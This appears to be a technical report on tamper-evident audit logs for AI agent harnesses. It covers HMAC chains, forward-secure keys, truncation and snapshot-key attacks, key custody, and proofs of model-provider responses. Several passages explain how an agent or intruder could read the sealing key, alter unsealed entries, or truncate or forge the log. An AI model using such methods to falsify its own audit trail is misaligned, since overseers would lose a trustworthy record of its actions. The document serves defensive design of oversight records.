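Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested an HMAC chain of the kind described above. The log held signed human decisions about whether a halted agent might resume. Fernandez made logs of ten entries and tampered with them in five ways, with 100 trials of each:

- changing a field in a middle entry
- deleting the middle entry
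- swapping the first two entries
- replacing a tag with random characters
- forging the first entry's tag and copying the forged value into the second entry's link.

The checker detected all 500 attempts, but none of them removed the last entries. If an intruder removes the last three of ten entries, the seven remaining tags are still correct, so the checker finds no error. Fernandez's claim that "any deletion or reordering of entries breaks the chain" is therefore too strong.

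The result is useful as a test of the program, since a checker that didn't compare the links, for example, would have missed some of these changes. It provides little evidence about HMAC, whose security is supported by years of analysis, and repeating the same deterministic check 100 times adds little to doing it once. Tests of truncation at several points, an attacker with the key, and a restart from an old copy of the log would have been more informative.

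### Parallel agents, crashes and new files

Chains can also break without an attacker. If two agents finish their tool calls at the same moment, both may read tag 5 as the latest and write an entry 6. The auditor then finds two entries with the same number and predecessor. One solution is to let only one process write at a time. Zhou ran 20 calls in parallel and obtained one valid chain with all 20 entries, and Fernandez got 800 valid entries from 16 threads that shared a lock. Such a chain shows the order in which entries were written, which may differ from the order of the actions themselves. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore let the recorder mark calls that ran at the same time, so that a reader does not infer a cause from the order alone.

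The other solution is to keep a separate chain for each agent. This avoids waiting but makes it easier for a whole chain to disappear. If a main log records the start of each chain, and later its last number and tag, the auditor knows which chains to ask for and how long they should be.

A crash during a write can leave half an entry at the end of the file. *Traceable World State* (2026), which describes a similar log for robots, does not cover recovery from this in its prototype. CATP removes the fragment and returns to the last complete entry. CATP also blocks an action if it cannot first save its decision to allow that action. Zhou tested this with simulated faults but not with a real power loss. Moving the fragment to another file and adding an entry that records the recovery would be safer for later investigation.

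An intruder can also exploit automatic recovery. *Secure Logging with Crash Tolerance* (Blass and Noubir, 2017) describes an attack in which the intruder removes entries and then crashes the machine, so that the log looks just as it would after a power failure. The paper's system, SLiC, encrypts each entry and writes it to an unpredictable position in the file, so the newest entries are no longer together at the end. This is a considerable drawback for a log that monitors need to read, because they can't simply follow the file as it grows.

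Operators also start new log files regularly, often daily. If every file begins its chain from the same fixed value, somebody can remove Tuesday's file without affecting Monday's or Wednesday's. The first entry of each new file should therefore cover the previous file's last tag and entry count. Bindschaedler and colleagues link batches of 100 entries in a similar way, so an auditor can detect a missing batch from the next batch's reference to it. When the operator deletes old files after their retention period, an auditor can still check the rest if she has a trustworthy copy of the tag from which the oldest remaining file continues.

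### A draft format for agent audit trails

Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a common format that deals with several of these cases. Every record is a JSON object with twelve required fields. Entry 5 would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value for entry 5 |
|---|---|
| record_id | A random identifier |
| timestamp | 10:06:30, with the date and time zone |
| agent_id, agent_version, session_id | The agent, its software version and the session |
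| action_type | tool_call |
| action_detail | The tool's name, pay_invoice, and a fingerprint of the arguments |
| outcome | success |
| trust_level | A grade from L0 to L4 for how well the agent has proved its identity |
| record_phase | Whether the harness wrote the record before, during or after the action |
| parent_record_id | The identifier of entry 4 |
| prev_hash | The SHA-256 fingerprint of entry 4 in canonical JSON |

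For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record before any action that moves money, so this payment would have one record before it and one after. Neither would show the payee or the amount, because the draft protects privacy by logging only a fingerprint of the tool arguments. A monitor or auditor would need a second, readable store to find out what the agent did.

The chain has no key, and signatures are optional. The only signature method the draft specifies is ECDSA with P-256, a 256-bit elliptic curve of the type whose security Valsorda doubts. A session should end with a closing record that contains a count and a combined fingerprint, but without signatures, an intruder who truncates the log can write a new closing record to match. If the closing record is missing, the draft recommends that a monitoring system add one and mark it as crash recovery, which could give a truncated log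 an official ending. Each branch of parallel work gets its own session, and a record in the parent session names it.

The draft's method for erasing personal data could also let an intruder disguise a deletion as an authorised erasure. The operator replaces the record with a "tombstone", which keeps the original record's fingerprint so that a checker will accept the broken link. The tombstone also keeps any signature from the original record, but that signature covers the erased content, so nobody can use it to check the tombstone. An intruder could therefore replace the payment record with a tombstone that cites a privacy request. The auditor would see that a record was gone, but not whether anyone had authorised its removal. *aiAuthZ* handles this better because its chain covers fingerprints of the contents from the start, so the operator can erase the contents without breaking a link.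 The erasure becomes a new entry in the chain.

Sharif's draft is a proposal, not a standard. The current version, dated 19 August 2026, expires on 19 February 2027, and its "Standards Track" label reflects only its author's intention. The IETF listed the March version as an individual submission that no IETF publication stream had taken up. The draft also has competitors. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026), another August draft, names four proposals besides Sharif's for recording agents' actions.

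## Changing the key so that a break-in cannot rewrite the past

A chain of tags protects the log only while the key stays secret, and the harness needs the key in memory whenever it seals an entry. An intruder with administrator rights on the harness's machine can read it there, and so can the agent if one of its tools runs commands under the harness's account. If the key never changes, whoever reads it can rewrite the log from entry 1 and give every entry a correct tag. The usual defence is to change the key after every entry and erase the old one, so that a stolen key can't be used to forge tags for entries already sealed.

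### A break-in at entry 900

Before the log begins, the harness creates a random key K(1) and gives a copy to a trusted machine, such as the auditor's. After sealing entry n, it computes the next key with a hash function and overwrites the old one:

K(n+1) = H(K(n))

T(n) = HMAC(K(n), n ‖ entry(n) ‖ T(n−1))

Anyone with K(900) can compute K(901), but nobody can work backwards from K(901) to K(900). Cryptographers call this forward security. The auditor starts from her copy of K(1), derives the same keys and checks each tag.

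Suppose an intruder takes full control just after the harness has sealed entry 900 and moved on to K(901). The log has 1,000 entries when the auditor collects it.

| What the intruder tries | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Change entry 850 | Tag 850 is wrong, and he could not compute a new one without K(850) |
| Delete entry 850 | Entry 851 follows entry 849, and its tag covers a tag that is missing |
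| Delete entries 881 to 900 and let the log continue | Nobody on the machine can write a valid entry 881, because K(881) is gone |
| Delete everything after entry 880 and stop the log | All 880 remaining tags are correct, so she needs a checkpoint or a count to notice |
| Change, delete or invent entries from 901 onwards | Nothing, because he has the keys |

Forward security makes truncation harder to hide, though it does not prevent it. With a fixed key, a harness that restarts after the cut continues from the shortened file. If the key changes over time, the harness cannot recover the earlier key it would need to add valid entries after the cut, so the next heartbeat will be missing and reveal the truncation.

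The auditor does not know that the break-in happened at entry 900. If the intruder leaves the old entries alone, all 1,000 tags are correct and nothing in them shows where the intruder began writing.

Checking a single late entry takes more work than with a fixed key. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes this as a practical limit, since a verifier checking entry 900 must first derive the 899 keys that follow K(1). This may matter for small devices with long logs. An ordinary computer can derive a million keys in about a second, and an auditor who checks often can save every thousandth key on her own machine.

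### Bellare and Yee's definition

Bellare and Yee defined the property in 1997 and called it forward integrity. Their definition extends the game cryptographers use for an ordinary MAC by splitting time into periods, each with its own key. In every period the attacker may ask for tags on messages of his choice. At a moment he chooses, he breaks in and receives the current key. He wins if he then produces a correct tag for an earlier period, on a message he had not submitted in that period.

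Changing the key more often leaves fewer entries open to rewriting. If the key changes every hour and the break-in comes at 10:50, the intruder gets the key that sealed everything since 10:00, which probably includes the traces of the attack. If the key changes after every entry, the intruder can rewrite almost nothing.

### Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, field by field

In 1998, Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described a complete system that changes the key after every entry. They had in mind devices such as electronic wallets, which keep a log in hostile surroundings and meet a trusted bank computer only now and then. For entry 5, the payment to the translators, the scheme uses these values:

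| Value | How the harness obtains it | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| D(5), the data | The tool, payee, amount and result | Goes into the log in encrypted form |
| W(5), the entry type | A label such as "payment", which determines who may read the entry | Goes into the log |
| A(5), the authentication key | hash("Increment Hash", A(4)) | The harness erases it after use |
| K(5), the encryption key | hash("Encryption Key", W(5), A(5)) | The harness erases it after use |
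| E(5), the encrypted data | D(5) encrypted with K(5) | Goes into the log |
| Y(5), the chain value | hash(Y(4), E(5), W(5)) | Goes into the log |
| Z(5), the tag | MAC of Y(5) under A(5) | Goes into the log |

The different labels inside the two hashes make them produce separate keys. The trusted machine can give a reader K(5) to decrypt entry 5, but the reader cannot work out A(5) from it and so cannot forge the entry. If a reader lies about the entry's type, the key they receive won't decrypt the entry.

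The order of the steps also matters, because an intruder who arrives after the harness has computed Z(5) but before it has erased A(5) can still rewrite entry 5.

When the harness starts a log, it sends its first key to the trusted machine and records the reply. If no reply comes in time, it writes an entry saying so and closes the log. Without this step, an intruder could later delete the whole file and pretend that the reply had never arrived. When the harness finishes a log, it writes a closing entry and erases the last keys. An agent's harness could do this after every session, so that an intruder who arrives in the afternoon would find no key for the morning's sessions and could not add entries to their logs.

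Schneier and Kelsey encrypt every entry, which a monitor of agents would not want. The harness can instead write D(5) in plain text and compute Y(5) from it directly. The protection against alteration stays the same, because the authentication keys do not depend on the encryption keys. However, an intruder who breaks in at entry 900 can then read the first 900 entries, which the original scheme prevents. The entry type also no longer controls who may read what and is only a label, though the tag still covers it.

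### Ma and Tsudik's objections

Ma and Tsudik analysed only the integrity of the scheme and treated each entry's type and encrypted data as a single message, so their objections also apply to a readable log. Besides truncation, they found a problem they call delayed detection, which arises when the person reading the log has no key. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, such a reader checks the chain values herself, which requires no key, and then sends only the last chain value and the last tag to the trusted machine. Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on the last chain value authenticates everything before it.

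That is true only if the last key was still secret. Suppose an intruder who breaks in at entry 900 changes entry 850. He recomputes the chain values from 850 to 1,000, which needs no key, and makes new tags for entries 901 to 1,000 with the keys he holds. Tags 850 to 900 are now wrong, but the reader cannot check them and the trusted machine never receives them. The trusted machine confirms tag 1,000, and the reader believes the altered entry. The trusted machine detects the forgery only when it receives the whole log and checks every tag.

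This attack does not work against an auditor who holds the first key and checks each tag. If readers depend on a trusted machine, sending it all the chain values and tags prevents the attack and requires little data, about 64 kilobytes for 1,000 entries.

In Ma and Tsudik's own scheme, the harness computes the single tag for the whole log like this:

C(n) = H(C(n−1) ‖ MAC(A(n), entry(n)))

The harness keeps two combined tags, made with two independent series of keys. Readers receive the first key of one series and can check the log without help. Only the trusted server has the first key of the other. A dishonest reader can therefore rewrite the log and compute a matching tag for the other readers, but not for the server. Ma and Tsudik concede that detection can be delayed, because the other readers remain deceived until the server checks. They call this "a definite drawback" and use public-key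 signatures to avoid it.

### The gap between an event and its seal

All these schemes assume that the harness seals an entry the moment the event happens, but on real computers there is a delay. When a program on a Linux machine opens a file, for example, the kernel (the core of the operating system) creates a record and queues it. A separate program later takes the record from the queue and writes it to the log, where it is sealed. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) puts this delay at 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains full control within that time can remove the records of the break-in before they are sealed, so forward security does not protect them.

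A quarter of a second is long enough for some attacks. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, timed available attack programs for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them gained full control within 15 milliseconds.

If a harness collects entries in memory and seals them in batches, an agent that runs a harmful command could alter the entry that records the command before the harness seals it. The harness can protect the record of the request by writing separate entries for the request and the result, and sealing the request before passing on the call. A command that takes over the harness can still falsify the result.

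### Sealing inside the kernel

Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, which computes each record's tag inside the kernel when the record is created, before it enters the queue. Each record gets its own key, and the system computes 200,000 keys in advance to save time. According to *Logging to the Danger Zone*, KennyLoggings slows programs that generate many log records by 8 to 11%.

*Faster Yet Safer* (Hoang, Wu and Yuan, 2022) presented two faster systems, QuickLog and QuickLog2. Most MACs built on a cipher have to prepare each key before its first use, which is wasteful when each key seals only one record. QuickLog avoids this by running the AES cipher with a fixed public key, so AES only scrambles its input. QuickLog combines a separate secret key, which changes with each record, with the input and output of each scrambling step.

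QuickLog2 also replaces the separate tags with one combined tag. It combines them using the bit-by-bit operation that stream ciphers use, which is much faster than Ma and Tsudik's hash. The order of the tags doesn't affect the result, so if all records shared a key, an intruder could swap two records without changing the combined tag. Because each record has its own key, a record that moves to another position gets a different tag. An intruder also can't truncate the log and pass off the first 899 records as the whole, because that would require removing tag 900 from the combined tag, and the system has erased both that tag and its key.

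Hoang and colleagues compared the three systems on the same server:

| | KennyLoggings | QuickLog | QuickLog2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealing a 256-byte record | 362 nanoseconds | 366 nanoseconds | 205 nanoseconds |
| Checking it | 529 nanoseconds | 73 nanoseconds | 73 nanoseconds |
| Slowdown of four server programs | 8.8 to 10.7% | 7.3 to 9.4% | 4.4 to 5.9% |
| Slowdown of seven scientific programs | 9.5 to 15.5% | 5.1 to 9.9% | 2.7 to 5.2% |
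| Secret data in memory | 3.2 megabytes | 32 bytes | 48 bytes |

These differences matter for kernel logs, which can grow by millions of records a day, but they hardly matter for a harness that writes 10,000 entries a day.

Hoang and colleagues also found a flaw in the argument for KennyLoggings' security, and this one does concern harnesses. KennyLoggings uses the same value to seal a record and to derive the next key. Bellare and Yee's proof, on which it relies, requires two separate values. The flaw is not a known attack, and a stronger assumption about the hash function can repair the argument. But the simple formula K(n+1) = H(K(n)) has the same weakness. A more careful harness keeps a secret state S(n), from which it derives both the sealing key and the next state:

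K(n) = HMAC(S(n), "seal")

S(n+1) = HMAC(S(n), "next")

This requires one extra HMAC per entry. The harness then has to erase the old state as well as the old key, and the auditor keeps S(1) instead of K(1).

### Newer systems

KennyLoggings and QuickLog require a modified kernel, which few operators want to maintain. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, which needs no kernel changes because it runs in a part of Linux that accepts small, checked programs. Each processor core has its own key and combined tag, so the cores don't wait for each other.

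Nitro also helps the auditor locate damage, which a combined tag alone cannot do. It periodically stores a copy of the current combined tag in the log. An intruder could use an unencrypted copy to cut the log back to that point, so Nitro first encrypts the copy with a one-time value and then erases that value. If Nitro stores a copy after every 100 entries and an intruder who breaks in at entry 900 changes entry 850, the copies through entry 800 still match, so the auditor can trust the first 800 entries.

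In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Nitro lost almost no records under heavy load, while other systems lost between 31 and 98%. These losses matter because a seal cannot protect a record that the logger has dropped. Zhao and colleagues also report much higher overhead for QuickLog2 than its designers did, from 15.9 to 895.1% of the test program's own processor time. The two sets of figures are hard to compare because Zhao and colleagues counted all the processor time that the logger used and included stress tests.

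Mishra and Sekar's system, WinSeal, ties each key to the record's sequence number, so an auditor can still check record 501 if the logger drops record 500. WinSeal also sends records to a remote server, normally within 0.7 to 5 milliseconds. Sealing adds about 5.5% to the running time of demanding programs, and logging and sealing together add 15%. Mishra and Sekar point out that detection alone gives investigators little evidence. An intruder who deletes the whole log reveals that he was there, but not how he got in or what he touched. They see deterrence as the main benefit, since an intruder may prefer leaving traces that people could overlook to setting off a certain alarm.

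Many Linux systems also include forward-secure sealing in journald, their standard logging program, which changes the sealing key every 15 minutes by default. Ghaf, a platform for secure devices, documents a similar arrangement with HMAC-SHA-256 in *Forward Secure Sealing*. Its design record, *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs*, requires independent protection for every virtual machine, so that a break-in in one does not expose the logs of the rest. But in 2023, Dörre and Ottenhues reported several vulnerabilities in journald's sealing in *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*. They traced them to a gap between the theoretical model of the cryptography and the way the larger program used it.

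### Keys that survive in copies

Forward security depends on the harness erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey, Hoang and colleagues, and Nitro's designers all state this as an assumption, but erasure is easy to get wrong. A compiler may remove an instruction that overwrites a key because the program never reads that memory again. In Python and JavaScript, common languages for harnesses, a program has little control over how many copies of a value remain in memory. Using a small, separate sealing program written in a lower-level language avoids much of this.

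Keys are even harder to erase from a disk. In *SealFS*, Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz (2021) describe a system that derives no keys. It fills a file with random bytes and puts a copy on a USB stick for the auditor. For each write, it uses 20 of these bytes as the HMAC key and immediately overwrites them. They call the secure deletion of these bytes "arguably the weakest point of the system". On a magnetic disk, three to seven rounds of overwriting are enough in practice. On a solid-state drive, overwriting may not remove the old data, because the drive may write the new data to a different place. Derived keys don't avoid the problem, as Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz note, because a harness that has to survive a restart must save its current key somewhere.

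Agents often run in virtual machines or containers, which are packaged environments that an operator can copy, pause and restart. The tools that manage them make copies routinely, and a copy of the environment may include the key of that moment. Since every later key follows from an earlier one, one old copy can undo the protection of everything sealed after it. In the example, the intruder who arrives at entry 900 may find any of these:

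| Copy | Key in the copy | What he can now forge |
|---|---|---|
| A snapshot of the machine's memory, taken after entry 400 | K(401) | Entries 401 to 900 |
| A nightly backup that includes the saved key, made after entry 650 | K(651) | Entries 651 to 900 |
| A container image that somebody built after the harness had created its first key | K(1) | The whole log, in every container started from that image |

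Cloning a running container also copies its current key. Suppose the operator clones a container after entry 400, and the original sits idle while the clone continues to entry 900. The original still holds K(401), so an intruder who breaks into it can forge the clone's entries 401 to 900 without access to the machine that wrote them.

Restoring a snapshot also makes the harness reuse old keys for new entries. With HMAC, this produces two valid versions of the same entry. The problem is worse with QuickLog's MAC, which is safe only if each key seals a single record. Hoang and colleagues show how to combine the tags of three related records under one key into a valid tag for a fourth. This is another reason to prefer HMAC for agents that operators restart and clone freely.

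To guard against copied keys, the harness should create its first key when a container starts, not when somebody builds the image, and register it with the trusted machine. After a restore or a clone, it should start a new chain with a fresh key. Backups should exclude the key file. Better still, the sealing program can run on a separate machine or in a security chip, outside the environment that the operator copies. A checkpoint helps even if these measures fail. If the auditor has a copy of tag 800, an intruder with K(401) can still compute new tags, but he cannot make an altered history end in that tag.

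Forward security protects entries written before a break-in, but it does not stop an operator who deliberately kept the first key, K(1), from rewriting them.

### After the break-in

From entry 901 onwards, the intruder controls the program that seals the log and can make it seal whatever he wants. He can leave out his own actions, invent payments that never happened or log only routine entries. Schneier and Kelsey mention that he could also write entries about a fake attack several hours after the real one. Investigators would then trust everything before the fake attack, including entries from the hours when he was already in control. The auditor should therefore treat a date of compromise taken from the log as the latest possible date.

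Fresh keys from outside the machine can limit how long a stolen key remains useful, but only if the intruder no longer controls the machine when they arrive. Otherwise, the intruder receives the fresh keys too.

The damage also depends on how often entries leave the machine. Schneier and Kelsey treat this as a setting that the designer can adjust. If a break-in every minute were likely, the machine should send its entries away once or twice a minute. They add that the problem would not arise with a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine, because the logger could send each entry as it was written. Their electronic wallets had no such connection, but most agents have one, since many need a network to reach the model. Entries of 300 bytes add little traffic to it.

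The first defence for an agent log should therefore be to send each entry off the machine immediately. Forward-secure tags should protect the entries still waiting to be sent. Those entries can pile up during an outage, and Soriano-Salvador and Guardiola-Múzquiz warn that an intruder may cause one and make it look like an accident.

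## Who holds the key, and why every verifier can forge

The auditor in the earlier examples holds a copy of K(1), the first key, so she can check every entry in the log, but she could also have written every one herself. To check an entry, she recomputes its tag and compares it with the stored one. If she instead computes a tag for an invented entry and stores both, no other keyholder can tell the forgery from the harness's work. This is true of every MAC, because sealing and checking use the same key. A longer key or a stronger hash function doesn't prevent such forgeries, because the game that defines unforgeability covers only attackers without the key.

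Some designers want messages to be forgeable. Off-the-Record Messaging, a chat protocol from 2004, reveals its MAC keys once they are no longer needed. Anyone could then have forged an old message, so nobody can use it as proof against its author. A log that has to convince a judge needs entries that others could not have forged.

### Two logs that both verify

Suppose the law firm's client finds out that a newspaper has the summary of its contract, and sues. The firm and its outside auditor share the key that sealed the log, and each brings a copy of the log to court:

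| | The firm's log | The auditor's log |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 1 and 2 | Same text, same tags | Same text, same tags |
| Entry 3 | Email to counsel@example.org | Email to news@example.com |
| Tag 3 | Correct | Correct, but different from the firm's |
| Entries 4 and 5 | Same text | Same text |
| Tags 4 and 5 | Correct | Correct, but different from the firm's |

The judge obtains the key, recomputes all ten tags and finds no error. The chain shows that the two logs first differ at entry 3, but not which version the harness wrote. The firm may have rewritten the entry after the auditor made her copy, or she may have rewritten her copy. Somebody may also have stolen the key from either of them.

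It does not help the auditor to say that she wrote down tag 5 at noon that day, before anyone knew of a dispute, because she could have computed the tag last week. A copy she had left with an independent party at noon would help, and so would the mail gateway's own record of the message.

Changing the key after every entry doesn't prove who wrote entry 3 either. If the harness erased its old keys, only the auditor could have forged the entry later, which makes her more suspect. But the firm cannot prove that it kept no copy of K(1). The mathematician Gustavus Simmons faced the same problem with sensors for monitoring compliance with nuclear-test treaties, because neither country could accept the other being able to forge the readings.

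### Where the key can live

Every auditor who has the key can forge, wherever the operator keeps its own copy. The choice of place determines who else can:

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can get a false entry sealed without copying it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's environment, such as a file its commands can read | The agent, anyone whose planted instructions it follows, and the operator | The same parties |
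| The harness | The operator, an intruder in the harness, and any agent tool that runs under the harness's account | Anyone who can feed the harness false results |
| A separate sealing process | Whoever administers the machine it runs on | Whoever controls the harness |
| A gateway between the harness and the tools | Whoever administers the gateway | Whoever controls a tool that returns false results through it |
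| A hardware module or cloud key service | Normally nobody | Anyone with permission to request tags, and anyone who can grant that permission |

Moving the key out of the harness stops an intruder from stealing it, but not from requesting tags for false entries. The harm this does depends on the sealer. A separate process that keeps its own count can refuse to seal a second entry 850, so an intruder who arrives at entry 900 can only add to the log. A general-purpose key service keeps no count and computes a tag for any text that an authorised caller submits. An intruder with the harness's permissions could therefore rewrite the chain without seeing the key, by submitting a new entry 850, then entry 851 with entry 850's new tag, and so on to the end of the log.

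A gateway receives the calls directly, without depending on the harness's account of them. In *aiAuthZ*, each user has an HMAC key and tags every message to the agent. The gateway checks the tag with its own copy of that key, so it could also forge a message in which a user orders a payment. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges this and concludes that the record proves authenticity to the operator but not to an outside adjudicator who distrusts the operator.

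Gateways between the harness and the model can do more damage. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu et al., 2026) studies routers that forward requests to several model providers. Such a router decrypts all the traffic, so a malicious one can rewrite a tool call before the harness receives it. If the router also sealed the log, it would give the altered call a correct tag. The paper's system, AEGIS, moves the code that handles decrypted traffic into an enclave, a protected area of the processor that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before sending anything, the client checks which program the enclave is running. This program has 851 lines and adds about six milliseconds per request.

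AEGIS does not seal logs, but an enclave could hold a sealing key in the same way, so the operator would have no copy. Everyone would have to trust the chip's maker instead. Physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from the chip's behaviour might still extract the key, and Xie and colleagues leave both out of their analysis.

### One tool's rules

Bernstein is a program that coordinates agents' tasks, screens their tool calls and records each action in an HMAC chain. Its operator guide, *HMAC-chained audit log*, says to keep the key in a file outside the log's directory, so that someone who can write to the log cannot also read the key, and never to include it in a container image. Except on Windows, Bernstein will not start if any account other than the file's owner can access the key. If no key exists, the program creates a random one. According to the guide, this is acceptable on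 a developer's laptop, but in production the operator should supply a key from a secrets manager. Bernstein reads the key once at startup because calling a key service for each entry would add a network delay to every write.

These rules are sensible against an intruder who has reached the log through another account, but they do not protect the key from an agent whose commands run under Bernstein's own account.

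To change the key, the operator stops the program, checks the chain, stores a fingerprint of the log files and moves them to a read-only archive. The operator then installs the new key and restarts the program, which begins a new chain. The guide recommends doing this once a year, and when staff leave or somebody may have stolen the key. Changing the key without archiving the old log first causes a false alarm, because the old tags don't match the new key.

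The procedure has gaps. The new chain starts from 64 zeros instead of the old chain's last tag, so a whole archived year could disappear and the current log would still verify. Entries have no key identifier, so an auditor has to work out from the archive which key applies. The guide also tells operators to keep the old key "alongside the archive", where anyone who obtains both can rewrite the year with correct tags. Each chain has only one key, "to keep verification simple for auditors", so every auditor who checks the log can also forge it.

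### Deriving keys from a master key

An operator with many agents can avoid storing a key for each by computing the keys from one master key, M:

K(agent, session) = HMAC(M, "log seal" ‖ agent ‖ session)

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, lists this kind of derivation among the uses of its HMAC keys. The operator can recreate any session's key when needed. An auditor investigating one session receives only that session's key, from which she cannot work out M or any other key. The parts need clear boundaries here too, or agent 1 in session 12 would get the same key as agent 11 in session 2.

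M should be used only to derive session keys. If the harness also sealed log entries with M, an entry that matched a derivation input would have a session key as its tag, and anyone who could read the log could read that key.

A thief who copies the master key M can forge entries for every agent and every session, past and future. If the operator derives a log's first key, K(1), from M, that log also loses forward security against anyone who has M, because they can compute K(1). M should therefore stay on a machine that only issues keys, and each harness should receive only the key for its current session. If the operator loses M and has kept no derived keys, nobody can check any of the logs again. Using a new master key each year limits the damage from theft or loss to one year's logs.

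### A thousand agents and four auditors

Suppose 1,000 agents, each with its own harness, report to four auditors. The auditors may work for competing firms or different governments, so none should be able to forge an entry that another would accept.

| Arrangement | Sealing keys in total | Keys in each harness | Secrets each auditor stores | Who can forge an entry that auditor 1 accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
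| One key for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 | The operator, any harness and the other three auditors |
| One key per agent | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | The operator, that agent's harness and the other three auditors |
| One key for each pair of agent and auditor | 4,000 | 4 | 1,000 | The operator and that agent's harness |
| The same, derived from one master key per auditor | 4,000 | 4 | 1 | The operator and that agent's harness |

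Only the last two arrangements meet the requirement. Each entry then carries four tags, one for each auditor, which take up 128 bytes instead of 32. Even if three auditors pool their keys, they cannot forge an entry that the fourth would accept. If every agent also has ten sessions a day with separate keys, the total is 40,000 new keys a day, but nobody has to store them because they can be derived when needed.

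But separate keys have drawbacks. An auditor can check only her own tag, so a faulty or dishonest harness could give auditor 1 a correct tag and the others random bytes. Auditor 1 would accept an entry that the others would reject. The operator could also send each auditor a different log with correct tags, and they would notice only if they compared copies. A fifth auditor needs 1,000 more keys and can't check older entries until somebody computes new tags for her. With digital signatures, 1,000 key pairs would serve any number of auditors.

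### Services that check tags without revealing the key

A key service can use permissions, rather than mathematics, to let someone check tags without letting them create any. AWS creates HMAC keys inside hardware modules, and the keys never leave the service unencrypted. According to AWS's *GenerateMac*, a caller needs one permission to create a tag. Checking a tag requires a different permission, which the key's owner can also grant to other organisations' accounts. When an auditor with only the second permission submits an entry and its tag, the service recomputes the tag and reports whether the two tags match. It never gives her a tag that she could attach to an entry of her own.

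The operator has to set this up deliberately. AWS's *Default key policy* shows that the web console gives ordinary users of an HMAC key both permissions. Key administrators cannot use the key at first, but the same page warns that they can change the policy to give themselves permission. The account that owns the key has full access.

This would change the dispute over entry 3. Suppose an independent company owns the account that holds the key, the harness may create tags, and the auditor may only check them. If both versions of the log verify, the auditor cannot have created the tags on hers alone, so both sets must have come from requests by the firm's side. That is evidence against the firm, provided the independent company gave the auditor no further access and the service works as AWS describes. If the firm owns the account, its administrators could have changed the permissions, forged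 the entries and then restored the permissions. If the auditor's employer owns it, she is again under suspicion.

The arrangement also has practical drawbacks. The service accepts at most 4,096 bytes per message, so the harness has to submit a fingerprint of any longer entry. Checking a million entries takes a million requests over the network, while an auditor with her own key could do it in seconds. Because the key never leaves the service in usable form, the auditor depends on the service for as long as the log needs checking. A key administrator can schedule the key for deletion, after which nobody can check any of the tags.

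### Old keys and lost keys

An operator who changes keys must keep the old ones, because checking an entry from 2026 requires the key from 2026. If the key changes every year and the log must stay checkable for ten years, the operator has to keep ten keys. For the 1,000 agents and four auditors above, the total is 40,000 keys, or 40 master keys if the operator derives the rest from them.

With derived keys, the key identifier in each entry can name the inputs, such as agent 17, session 3 and the 2026 master key. An auditor who has that master key can then compute the session key from these inputs. The identifier is not secret.

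Anyone who holds an old key that can still check entries can also forge them. An administrator who leaves in 2028 with a copy of the 2026 key cannot seal new entries once the firm has changed keys, but could still rewrite the log for 2026. The operator can guard against this by leaving a checkpoint of each year's last tag with an independent party. It can also check the old log, seal it again with a new key and destroy the old key. Later readers then have to trust whoever resealed the log, because they can no longer check the original tags.

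If the key is lost, the log's entries remain readable and may all be accurate, but the auditor can no longer distinguish a correct tag from 32 random bytes. She has to rely on whatever mail servers, banks and other outsiders recorded. Backups reduce the risk of losing the key, but each one is another copy that someone could use to forge tags.

### What the model provider's server sent

The harness's connection to the model provider also uses shared keys. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, begins with a handshake in which the server signs its part of the key exchange. The two sides then derive shared session keys, which protect all further messages. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) points out that because the client holds these keys, it can forge any message in its own recording of the session.

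Suppose the law firm blames the model for a wrong payment and produces a recording in which the provider's server returns a call to pay 9200 euros. The handshake carries the provider's genuine signature, and the response decrypts with a correct tag. But the firm had the session keys, so it could have encrypted that response itself.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, has the same flaw when it is made from the same recording. Zhang and colleagues consider a client that uses one to show that its recorded messages decrypt to a certain response and that all the tags are correct. That statement is also true of a forged recording. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) nevertheless describes an agent that records its own session and makes such a proof, with the session keys as private input. Unless somebody else saw the traffic or held part of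 the keys, the proof shows only that the recording is internally consistent.

DECO solves the problem by keeping part of the key from the client. The client and an outside verifier carry out the handshake together, and each ends up with a share of the MAC key:

K(server) = K(client) + K(verifier)

The server has the whole key and sees an ordinary connection. The client receives the encrypted response and sends it to the verifier, after which the client can't change it. The verifier reveals its share of the key only after that, and the client can then check the tags. To forge the response, the client would have had to act before it knew the key.

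The client also has to tag its own request, although neither party is allowed to know the whole key. With HMAC, the two parties jointly compute the state of the hash function after it has processed the inner key. They give this state to the client, who can then hash a long request alone, and they compute only the short outer hash together. Giving the client the inner state is safe because the client cannot produce a tag with it alone. In tests over a long-distance connection, the handshake took 2.85 seconds, the request 2.52 seconds and the proofs 3 to 13 seconds.

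The client can reveal only part of the response, which protects private data but allows misleading quotation. A firm could reveal "pay the invoice" from a response that read "do not pay the invoice". DECO therefore also requires the client to prove where the passage appeared in the response.

### Proofs for agents

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, applied this approach to agents that call models over the Internet. They used TLSNotary, a system in which a notary takes part in the session without seeing its content and then signs a commitment to it. The notary's signature lets people who were not present check the recording. They also tested a proxy inside an enclave, which sees the content but is faster. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the average times per message were:

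| | Time |
|---|---|
| Direct call | 1.80 seconds |
| Through the enclave proxy | 1.97 seconds |
| With a notary, first message | 2.46 seconds |
| With a notary, 32nd message | 6.61 seconds |

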